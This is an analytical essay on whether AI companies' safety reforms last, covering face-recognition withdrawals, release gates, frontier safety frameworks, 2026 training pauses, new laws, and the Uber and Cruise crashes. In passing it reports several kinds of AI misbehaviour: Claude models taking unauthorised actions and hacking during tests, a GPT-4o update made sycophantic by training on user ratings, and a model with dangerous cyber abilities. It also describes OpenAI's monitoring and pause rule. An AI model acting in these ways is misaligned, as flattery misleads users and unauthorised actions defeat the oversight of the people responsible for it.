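After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, protests against police violence spread across the United States. On 8 June IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to Congress in support of police reform, and IBM said it would stop selling face recognition (Fortune, 2020). Two days later Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use, which it hoped would give Congress time to write suitable rules (Fortune, 2020). On 11 June Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until there was a federal law.

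Amazon resisted two years of criticism of Rekognition, then changed its policy within weeks of a killing in which face recognition played no part. No new product failure prompted these announcements. The earlier tests still mattered, because they gave protesters and reporters a specific reason to connect the technology with racial injustice. IBM's exit probably mattered too, since it left Amazon defending sales that a large competitor had just renounced. But if a company's own incident led it to reform, we would expect Amazon to have acted in 2018.

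Meta's withdrawal had more to do with the law. Facebook used face recognition to suggest whom to tag in a photo, and users in Illinois sued under a state law that requires consent before a company collects such data. A judge approved a $650 million settlement in February 2021. That November the company, by then called Meta, said it would shut the system down and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. It cited growing public concern and the lack of clear rules. The settlement had shown that keeping the system could be expensive, but it may not be the whole explanation, because Meta was also in the middle of a scandal over internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee.

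### Where the limits stand

| Limit | How the company enforces it | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Google Photos: no labels for apes or monkeys | In the software | In place in May 2023; no comparable test since |
| IBM: no general-purpose face recognition | It closed the service | Closed, but in 2023 IBM took a British government contract that includes face matching |
| Microsoft: no face recognition for US police | Contract terms and approval of customers | In its rules as of July 2025, and extended to another service in 2024 |
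| Amazon: no face comparison by police in criminal investigations | Contract terms | Amazon said in June 2024 that it had kept to the limit |
| Meta: no face recognition on Facebook | It closed the system and deleted the data | Narrower uses returned from October 2024 |

**Microsoft** has tightened access to face recognition. In June 2022 it began requiring new customers to apply. That month it also announced the withdrawal of its classifiers of sensitive attributes, including the gender classifier it had repaired after *Gender Shades*. Microsoft now offers the service only to customers who work directly with its account teams, and they must choose from a list of permitted uses.

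In May 2024 Microsoft barred US police from using its OpenAI service for face recognition. It also barred police anywhere from using that service to identify people in real time through body-worn or dashboard cameras. Biometric Update reports that Microsoft had rejected a California police department's request for much the same use, a more specific refusal than most companies disclose.

Amazon extended its moratorium in May 2021 without explaining why or giving an end date, the Associated Press reported. The moratorium covers only one feature, face comparison, and only when police use it in criminal investigations. Organisations looking for victims of human trafficking kept their access, according to The Express Tribune.

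In early 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI had a project using Rekognition. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a civil rights group, accused Amazon of breaking its promise. Amazon told FedScoop that Rekognition has many features that don't analyse faces, and that nothing in the disclosure indicated a violation. That answer is consistent with the moratorium's wording, though it would disappoint anyone who thought Amazon had stopped selling Rekognition to law enforcement.

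A former employee, Charles Forrest, made a more serious allegation in a British employment case. According to his documents, UK police had run Amazon's face recognition against millions of mugshots. Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* notes that nobody had verified the documents and that Amazon denied breaching the moratorium. Amazon had earlier emphasised that the moratorium was not a legal obligation.

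Amazon still sells Rekognition itself. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes* says two features, for streaming video and bulk image analysis, closed to new customers in April 2026, but doesn't connect this with the police.

**IBM** has not reopened its general service, but in 2023 it signed a contract worth about $70 million to build a biometrics platform for Britain's police and immigration services. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 commitment because the platform was not for mass surveillance. Krishna's letter had objected to mass surveillance and racial profiling, but people who remembered only that IBM had left face recognition could reasonably feel misled.

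Meta brought facial recognition back three years after the shutdown, but it has not restored automatic tagging. It began comparing faces in suspicious advertisements with those of celebrities whom scammers often impersonate, and testing video selfies as a way to recover locked accounts. It said it would delete the face data after each comparison. Meta had mentioned fraud and identity checks as worthwhile uses when it closed the old system, so it did not break a promise.

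### Why some limits held

Cost explains much of why some restrictions have lasted and others haven't. Google loses almost nothing by keeping the gorilla label out of Google Photos, and restoring it would bring in no money to offset the risk. Its weapons exclusion became expensive once the Pentagon wanted advanced AI, and Google deleted it. Meta restored face recognition to reduce fraud, but not for the tagging feature that had cost it $650 million. US police departments are probably a small part of Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud businesses, and giving them up allows both companies to keep selling face recognition to other customers.

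Amazon and Microsoft also made their limits depend on Congress, which has still not passed the law they asked for. A promise to wait for legislation can therefore last for years without the company having to renew it, but it could end quickly if Congress passed a weak law.

People argue about Amazon's limit much more than Microsoft's, probably because of differences in enforcement rather than cost. Microsoft has to approve customers before they can identify faces, so it has a chance to notice when an applicant is a police department. Amazon put its limit in the terms of service, and critics told Biometric Update that the company never fully disabled the capability. Outsiders must rely on leaks, lawsuits and government disclosures to find out whether Amazon's customers follow the terms. Google's block is easier to check because anyone can test it with a picture of a gorilla.

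A feature's removal can also last simply because nobody is responsible for reversing it. Google has not said how accurate Photos would have to be before the "gorilla" label could return, or who would decide. The company can therefore leave the block in place indefinitely, whether or not it has fixed the fault that prompted it.

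## Release gates: who can stop a launch

A release gate is meant to catch faults before a product launches, whereas a withdrawal comes after somebody has complained. But blocking a launch delays a product the company wants to sell, often while a competitor is already selling a similar one.

### The parts of a gate

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is one of the more complete published designs for a release gate. It covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

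Suppose OpenAI wants to launch a model that knows a lot of biology. Automated tests measure how much it could help someone make a biological weapon, from the first idea to the weapon's release. Testers use a version that almost never refuses, since an attacker might find a way around refusals. If the results are unclear, they can commission slower work, such as laboratory studies.

OpenAI classes a model's capability as "High" if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It classes a model as "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must have safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified adequate ones.

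The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reads the results and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's leadership makes the decision and can reject the group's advice. The Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions and, since the October 2025 agreements, has itself been able to halt a release. The process should also produce a report on the model's capabilities, another on its safeguards, a record of the group's reasoning, and a public summary that OpenAI may redact.

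Any part of this gate can be weakened when a rival is about to launch. The company can shorten the test, for example. The Decoder noted that the framework came out shortly after reports that OpenAI had cut its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4. The Financial Times reported that some testers now had days instead of months. Automation does make some tests faster, and Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, responded that OpenAI had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

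The threshold depends on words like "meaningful", and OpenAI treats test scores as one input to a broader judgement, so the same results could support a different conclusion when the launch date is close. The people who make that judgement are also responsible for the company's market position. A company can also weaken the record by publishing it late, or by calling the launch an experiment that doesn't need a record yet.

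### The launches of 2023

In January 2023 The New York Times described an internal Google presentation on how to respond to ChatGPT. Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI and to create a "green lane" to get products through fairness and ethics review faster.

That April, Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's Responsible Innovation team, had already told colleagues they might have to compromise. Google scored products on their readiness for launch. Child safety still had to reach 100%, but she suggested that 80% or 85% might be enough for fairness.

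Members of Jen Gennai's team reviewed Bard, Google's chatbot, and concluded that it was not ready. The New York Times reported that two reviewers recommended blocking it and that Gennai altered their document to play down the dangers. Gennai said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks that the reviewers had missed. She told Bloomberg that she passed the analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business, who approved a limited, experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google said it was still investing in the teams that applied its AI Principles.

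Even by Gennai's account, the reviewers could not stop Bard. Google's published process allowed reviewers to decide against pursuing an application, but executives made the decision on Bard, the product that mattered most to the company. The executives may have been right that a labelled experiment with a waiting list was safe enough. Bard's early mistakes were mostly embarrassing, and the feared disasters did not follow.

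At Microsoft the gate seems to have failed differently. A joint Microsoft and OpenAI Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review powerful new models before either company released them. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that in late 2022 Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop the wider launch.

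Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it confirmed that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of the model. It said the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later.

A review that starts after a test has begun can end the test early, but it can't protect the people who have already taken part. In this case the test might have been a useful warning. When Microsoft opened the new Bing to more people in February 2023, the chatbot insulted some users and declared its love for a reporter. Within days, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns.

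OpenAI's own directors had also not been told about the missing approval. Keach Hagey reports in her 2025 book *The Optimist* that an independent director heard about the Indian test from an employee in a corridor, after a board meeting of several hours in which nobody had mentioned it. Hagey also writes that Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, could check this because the approval process was supposed to produce documents. She asked for them and found that the joint board had approved only one of the three.

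### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis. Google had tuned its image generator to show a range of people, but had not accounted for requests where doing so was plainly wrong. Google paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people about three weeks after the image generator launched.

In a memo that Semafor published, Sundar Pichai told staff that the results were "completely unacceptable" and promised structural changes, updated product guidelines, better launch processes, more thorough testing and technical fixes. Unlike most companies in the AI Incident Database, Google admitted that its launch process was part of the problem.

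The best evidence that Google kept its word is how long the feature stayed off. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had hoped to restore it within a couple of weeks. Google took six months, while competitors offered the same feature, and in August 2024 restored it first for paying customers who used it in English. Google said it had improved its tests, including deliberate attacks on its own system, and set clear product principles, which matches several of Pichai's promises. Somebody at Google apparently refused to restore the feature until it met a standard, though the repair may simply have been difficult.

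The promise about launch processes is harder to check. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without the safety report that usually accompanies a major model. Google told TechCrunch that it had tested the model and would publish the report at general availability, because this release was experimental. It published a short report weeks later. As with Bard, labeling the product "experimental" let Google release it before finishing part of the process. DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which approves model releases, is the sort of structure Pichai promised, but Google has not publicly connected it with the Gemini failure.

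### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. People posted examples of it praising absurd business plans and applauding users who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

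In its unusually frank explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like to hear that they are right, and the new signal weakened others that had kept flattery in check. The automated tests looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

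Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off and had concerns about its tone, but none formally reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test that measured it. The company gave more weight to favourable metrics than to a few testers' unease and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the metrics included how likely users were to come back each day, which suggests that the misleading measure was largely a commercial one.

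Afterwards OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour, including personality problems, deception, unreliability and invented facts, could block a launch. It promised to act on testers' qualitative judgement even when trials with users looked good. It also said it would test for sycophancy and let some users test models early.

These changes closely match the failure, which is good evidence that the incident caused them. Adding a test for flattery is fairly easy. The promise about judgement is harder to keep, because an executive who blocks a popular product when three testers dislike its tone has to explain the decision to colleagues whose targets depend on the launch.

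OpenAI did start measuring sycophancy. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that an early measurement in real conversations was 69% lower than GPT-4o's among free users and 75% lower among paying ones. Many users then complained that GPT-5 was cold, and within days OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, without the faulty update, for paying customers. The episode still showed how much demand there was for a warmer chatbot.

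There is no public example of OpenAI blocking a launch because of a model's personality. The launch it shelved in October 2026 shows that its safety tests can stop a model. It is harder to tell whether testers could stop a model that passed those tests and pleased its users, as the faulty GPT-4o did.

### Frameworks that no scandal produced

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties dangerous capabilities in its most advanced models to required safeguards. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December with its *Preparedness Framework*. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, more companies promised to write their own. The developers were mostly worried about things that AI could not yet do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and most of the frameworks were not prompted by a particular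 embarrassment. Some supporters also hoped that practices tried out voluntarily would later become law.

If the rival account of ethics washing is right, these documents should be better than ones written to quiet bad press. But they have been vulnerable to competition, and two companies have written that vulnerability into theirs.

OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so under its framework, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

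The clause has some justification, because a company prevents less harm by protecting its own model if anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from an unprotected one. But the last condition, that OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, sets a very low floor. If OpenAI's safeguards scored eight out of ten and a rival released a similar model with safeguards that scored two, OpenAI could drop to three and still meet the condition. A third company with the same clause could then cite both to justify weakening its own safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, and OpenAI's framework acknowledges the danger of a race to the bottom.

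The public acknowledgement is the most useful condition because it would leave a record. However, under the same framework, the Safety Advisory Group is to consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. So a rival's careless release could influence an ordinary decision without OpenAI invoking the clause or announcing anything.

In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outran its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also said that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that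 governments had acted slowly, and that one company could hardly meet the highest security requirements alone. The new policy, version 3.0, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk.

The point about tests is good, since a rule is hard to follow if nobody can tell when it applies. The argument about rivals is a weaker reason for a change, because Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. A promise to pause alone was valuable because it would hold even when others didn't pause. The difference was that Anthropic now had more to lose by keeping that promise.

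### Counting the revisions

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much these documents change and how much of the change their publishers disclose. Zhu collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, the threshold that triggers it or how strongly it binds the company. For each material change, Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

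Eight of the revisions came with an account that Zhu could check in this way. Those eight contained 392 material changes, and readers could not properly identify 252 of them (64%) from the accounts. For 134 of the 252, the account at least named the commitment, or the general kind of commitment, that had changed. The accounts gave no indication of the other 118, which were 30% of all the changes. The other four revisions were xAI's, and xAI published no account of any of them.

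One of Google DeepMind's thresholds used to cover AI that accelerated research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the pace of 2020–2024. The company removed the number and the years when it revised the threshold, though its announcement described the thresholds as sharper.

Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Readers could not properly identify 70% of the weakenings from the companies' accounts, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Zhu sees this gap as a sign of decoupling, since an organisation that keeps a policy for display would advertise what it adds and say little about what it weakens. But Zhu doesn't infer intent, and the people who write these accounts may simply be keen on the new parts.

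The 75% figure excludes 173 entirely new commitments. If we include them, just under half of all the changes were weakenings. The frameworks grew, but many older commitments became looser. Zhu's rules also count a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another.

Anthropic's version 3.0 was the largest revision in the study, with 86 material changes: 56 weakenings, 4 strengthenings and 26 additions. Anthropic usually publishes a marked-up copy showing every edit, but it did not for this version. In its announcement, the company explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments, but did not mention, among other things, that it no longer promised to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

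The study's main weakness is the coding. Zhu decided the disputed cases, but Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and no second person coded the documents independently. The models' codes often differed from Zhu's on whether an account had fully or only partly announced a change. On a sample of 50 commitments, two other Claude models classed 52% and 55% as unidentifiable, against Zhu's 58%, so the broad result does not depend on one coder.

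The frameworks are also thin by the standards of older industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic had the highest, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. A company that adopted the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54%, so companies could already have written much better ones.

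The governance results matter most for release gates. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" drastic steps such as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate", and it was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also worried that companies that compare their risk with competitors' could all lower their standards together.

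A company with a low score may still be careful, because the study scored written commitments and some companies may do more than they promise. Events in 2026 gave the leading companies a chance to show that they do.

### Three pauses in 2026

| Pause | What stopped | Length | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, summer | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents in which Claude acted without authorisation during tests |
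| OpenAI, August | Trial-and-reward training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, with the largest planned run on hold for longer | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that its model Astra had dangerous cyber abilities |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training | At least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment, with no incident behind it |

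OpenAI confirmed its pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which names the Hugging Face attack as one of two causes. Companies rarely link a change of practice to an incident this directly. But the pause was limited. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI still expected to ship new models soon and that the pause affected "further-out releases".

The more lasting change may be a new rule for stopping a training run. OpenAI used to concentrate its monitoring on the runs it thought most dangerous. It now monitors all tool-using training of this kind for models above a certain capability. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

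Most release gates let a product through unless somebody objects. Under this rule, the activity is supposed to stop unless somebody can show that it is safe, which makes the rule much harder to get around by letting time run out. The rule also requires monitoring, which OpenAI estimates adds about 20% to the computing being monitored, so there will be pressure to cut the monitoring.

OpenAI also applied the framework to Astra, determining on 7 August that the model might be Critical for cybersecurity. At that level, the framework calls for a halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused many uses of Astra but continued some training under its strictest security. On 1 September, it confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* and described the safeguards it was preparing for release. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most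 powerful cyber capabilities* that only a small group of testers would get access to the model's full abilities.

The 2025 framework said that OpenAI expected to update it before any model became Critical, but according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting it on 18 August. OpenAI can argue that it had specified the new safeguards by the time it was sure of the rating. The threshold had a real effect, because it caused costly delays. But OpenAI settled what the threshold required only after it had a model that seemed to cross it, when it had a strong interest in the answer.

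Anthropic set conditions for ending its summer pause. The company moved staff to security work, and each team had to meet certain criteria before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, adds that Anthropic had been moving about 150 product engineers to security since April, before the summer's incidents became public.

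Some people in the industry credited the pauses to an open letter from more than 1,100 employees of leading developers, which asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI development. If so, the incidents still led to the pauses indirectly, because they had prompted the letter. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the field needed predictable, verifiable slowdowns rather than "ad hoc decisions".

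Anthropic's delay in November is the best evidence that a company can stop without a scandal. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused it. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

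Amodei's denial is probably true about the immediate cause, although Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and so had a reason to play down any incident. The denial was specific enough that a leaked document could disprove it, and Anthropic has delayed a release before without an incident. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back its first Claude model for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe such a new technology was. Still, the summer's break-ins probably had some influence on how much security Anthropic wanted four months later.

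How much the delay set back AI development is also uncertain. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, far less than six weeks. Part of the difference is presumably due to smaller-scale research, which continues during the delay. Better security could still be worthwhile even if the delay barely slows AI development.

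In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that when a leading company behaves responsibly, others come under pressure to match it, partly because good job candidates choose where to work on that basis. Karpf had objected to the first part of the essay that September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agreed that a commercial race was dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to list its shares, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself.

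Anthropic's record is an odd reversal of decoupling, because its practice was better than its policy. In February the company dropped its written promise to pause, and it then paused twice in the same year. But the decision to pause now depends much more on its leaders' judgement, and a successor who preferred to keep training would break fewer promises by doing so.

### What the law makes of a framework

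California has made it riskier for a company to ignore its published framework. Since January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish one and follow it. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. A company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million, about nine hours of revenue for a product that brings in $1 billion a year. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

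The act does not set the standard that a framework must meet, and it gives no official the power to stop a release. This gives companies a reason to be vague, since a company that promises something precise is easier to fine than one that promises to act "as appropriate". So far, Zhu's figures don't show companies retreating faster because of it. Weakenings made up 78% of the traced changes in revisions completed before the act took effect and 72% in later ones. Companies did not become more open either, as readers couldn't properly identify 60% of changes before and 67% after. Each period had only a few revisions, so neither difference means much.

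Anthropic now also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, in which it promises justifications in terms very close to the California act's. Version 3.0 of its main policy moved some security-audit commitments there without mentioning the move. The framework lists its changes, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so outsiders can't check the list against them. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction, for which a marked-up copy would be enough.

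New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and it sets fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The legislature's original bill would also have created a legal release gate by forbidding the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban.

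The European Union comes closer to having a regulator that can stop a launch. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. The code requires them to reassess their safety frameworks at least once a year, explain how and why they changed them, and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the developer if it refuses. This power applies mainly to models already on the market. The code also lets each company write its own risk thresholds.

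In the United States, Congress has not passed a law of this kind. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would ask of a company before launch:

- Representative Lori Trahan's **FRONTIER Act** sets no binding federal safety standards.
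- Senator Adam Schiff's **MONITOR Act** would require the government's approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- The **SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Amodei's essay includes several of the same proposals, such as embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Under Schiff's bill, a company facing a rival's launch could still argue that its tests were good enough, but it would have to persuade an official who gains nothing from the company launching first. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three for which Transformer reports a Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed.

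## Incidents with victims: what courts and regulators added

Officials already have the power to stop some AI products. A company that wants to run driverless cars in California needs permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which can suspend them immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to the public. Unlike photo apps, driverless cars therefore allow a test of whether reforms last longer when an incident brings legal enforcement as well as embarrassment. Privacy orders and lawsuits over chatbots extend the test to other products.

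### Uber after the Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board investigated. It can't fine a company or order changes, but it publishes a report of its findings. Richards and colleagues note that most incidents in the AI Incident Database have no such report. One researcher used the public record of this crash to identify 24 sources of risk.

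The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people who cross away from a crosswalk. It switched her label between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and ignored her earlier positions after each change, so it couldn't predict her path. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second at that point before braking, and then not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the collision.

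Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking system, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

That left the operator in the driver's seat. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. Uber had put two people in each car until the previous autumn, when it switched to one so that it could run more cars.

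Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees and a list of core values, but no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. Robert Sumwalt, chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), blamed an organisation that "did not make safety the top priority", according to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019).

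Uber stopped testing the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its right to test there a week later. When it resumed in December 2018, it limited itself to a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had made changes that closely matched the failures:

- It put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away.
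- It kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and taught the software that pedestrians may cross anywhere.
- It created a safety department and made the safety and training teams independent of the engineers who developed and tested the software.
- It let any employee ask for testing to stop.

In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

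The law required hardly any of this. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, invited companies to submit safety assessments but did not require or approve them. Arizona asked for a statement of compliance only from companies testing with nobody in the car, and had no process for checking it. State bodies told investigators they had collected no safety information from the companies, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. ETSC's *“Inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash* (2019) reported that the NTSB had called for a federal review before any test vehicle could use public roads.

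Uber's reforms were largely voluntary, though the company made them while it was under federal investigation and after a state had banned its tests. They were more thorough than almost anything that followed the scandals over chatbots and photo labels, probably in large part because someone had died and investigators could explain in detail how it happened.

The largest reform was a safety management system, a formal way of finding risks across an organisation and checking that the controls work. In May 2019 Uber expected to need four or five years to finish it. The company was still making promises in August 2020, when it said it would publish more safety information, according to *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* (Laing, 2020). That December it sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, a rival developer. *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (Chapman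 and Hull, 2020) reported that Uber would also invest $400 million in Aurora and receive 26% of the company.

Uber's safety department had lasted about two years, but some of it survived the sale to Aurora. Nat Beuse, who led safety at Uber's unit, became Aurora's head of safety. Axios' *Aurora offers an open book test for self-driving cars* (2021) credits him with helping establish the unit's new approach after the death. Aurora has said its own safety management system builds on Uber's "impressive groundwork", though it had an interest in praising a unit it had just bought. Beuse was still Aurora's chief safety officer in October 2025, according to Humanetics' *Nat Beuse Speaker for 2025 North American Safety Summit* (2025). By then Aurora was running commercial trucks without drivers.

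### What Cruise left out

In 2023 Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary, was carrying passengers around San Francisco in driverless cars. On 2 October a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and did not detect her underneath. The car then tried to pull over, dragging her more than 20 feet.

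Cruise met regulators the next day. Its employees tried to show NHTSA a video, but the part showing the dragging did not play, and nobody described it. The written report Cruise filed that afternoon also omitted the dragging. So did another report filed ten days after the crash, although Cruise had by then given NHTSA the full video. The California DMV said Cruise had not told it about the manoeuvre either.

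On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives as grounds that the vehicles were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could apply to get the permits back, but the department would decide when Cruise had done enough. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped running driverless cars nationwide.

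In November Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless vehicles. Cruise and GM owned them all, so the recall was in effect a software update for their own fleet. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, and describes the recall as voluntary, made "in an abundance of caution". The update would have kept the car still on 2 October, but it did not address the employees' failure to mention the dragging.

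A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found no intention to mislead regulators, but it blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, Fortune (2024) reported. Cruise accepted the firm's conclusions. In February 2024 it appointed Steve Kenner, who had long experience of safety in the car industry, as chief safety officer. Cruise said he would work directly with the board, though he reported to the company's president. Cruise had announced in December 2023 that it would cut 24% of its workforce, and GM was reducing its spending on the company by about $1 billion in 2024, according to The Star's *GM Cruise robotaxi unit names former Ford, Apple exec as safety chief* (2024).

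Legal penalties followed over the next year:

| Authority | Money | Continuing duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's utilities commission | $112,500 | None reported |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million | A plan to improve its crash reporting, and quarterly meetings for two years, with an optional third |
| Federal prosecutors, November 2024 | $500,000 | A safety compliance programme and annual reports for three years |

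The prosecutors' agreement with Cruise carried the strongest penalty. Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation, and the government could revive the criminal charge if the company broke its promises, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Few of the ethics offices and principles documents at other AI companies had comparable enforcement.

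### When the business ends

Less than a month later, on 10 December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. GM (2024) cited an increasingly competitive market and the time and money needed to expand the service, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. In February 2025 Cruise cut half of its nearly 2,300 staff, and Kenner left after a year in the job, NBC New York reported.

GM ended its robotaxi service with nearly two years left on NHTSA's order and nearly three on the prosecutors' agreement, so there was no service left for either to make safer. GM left the market rather than dropping safety measures to compete in it, and Uber likewise sold its whole programme, not just the safety department. The crashes probably contributed to both exits, since each company lost many months of progress while competitors kept driving. The fines can't have mattered much, as Cruise's came to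 about $2.1 million, less than a day of GM's expected savings.

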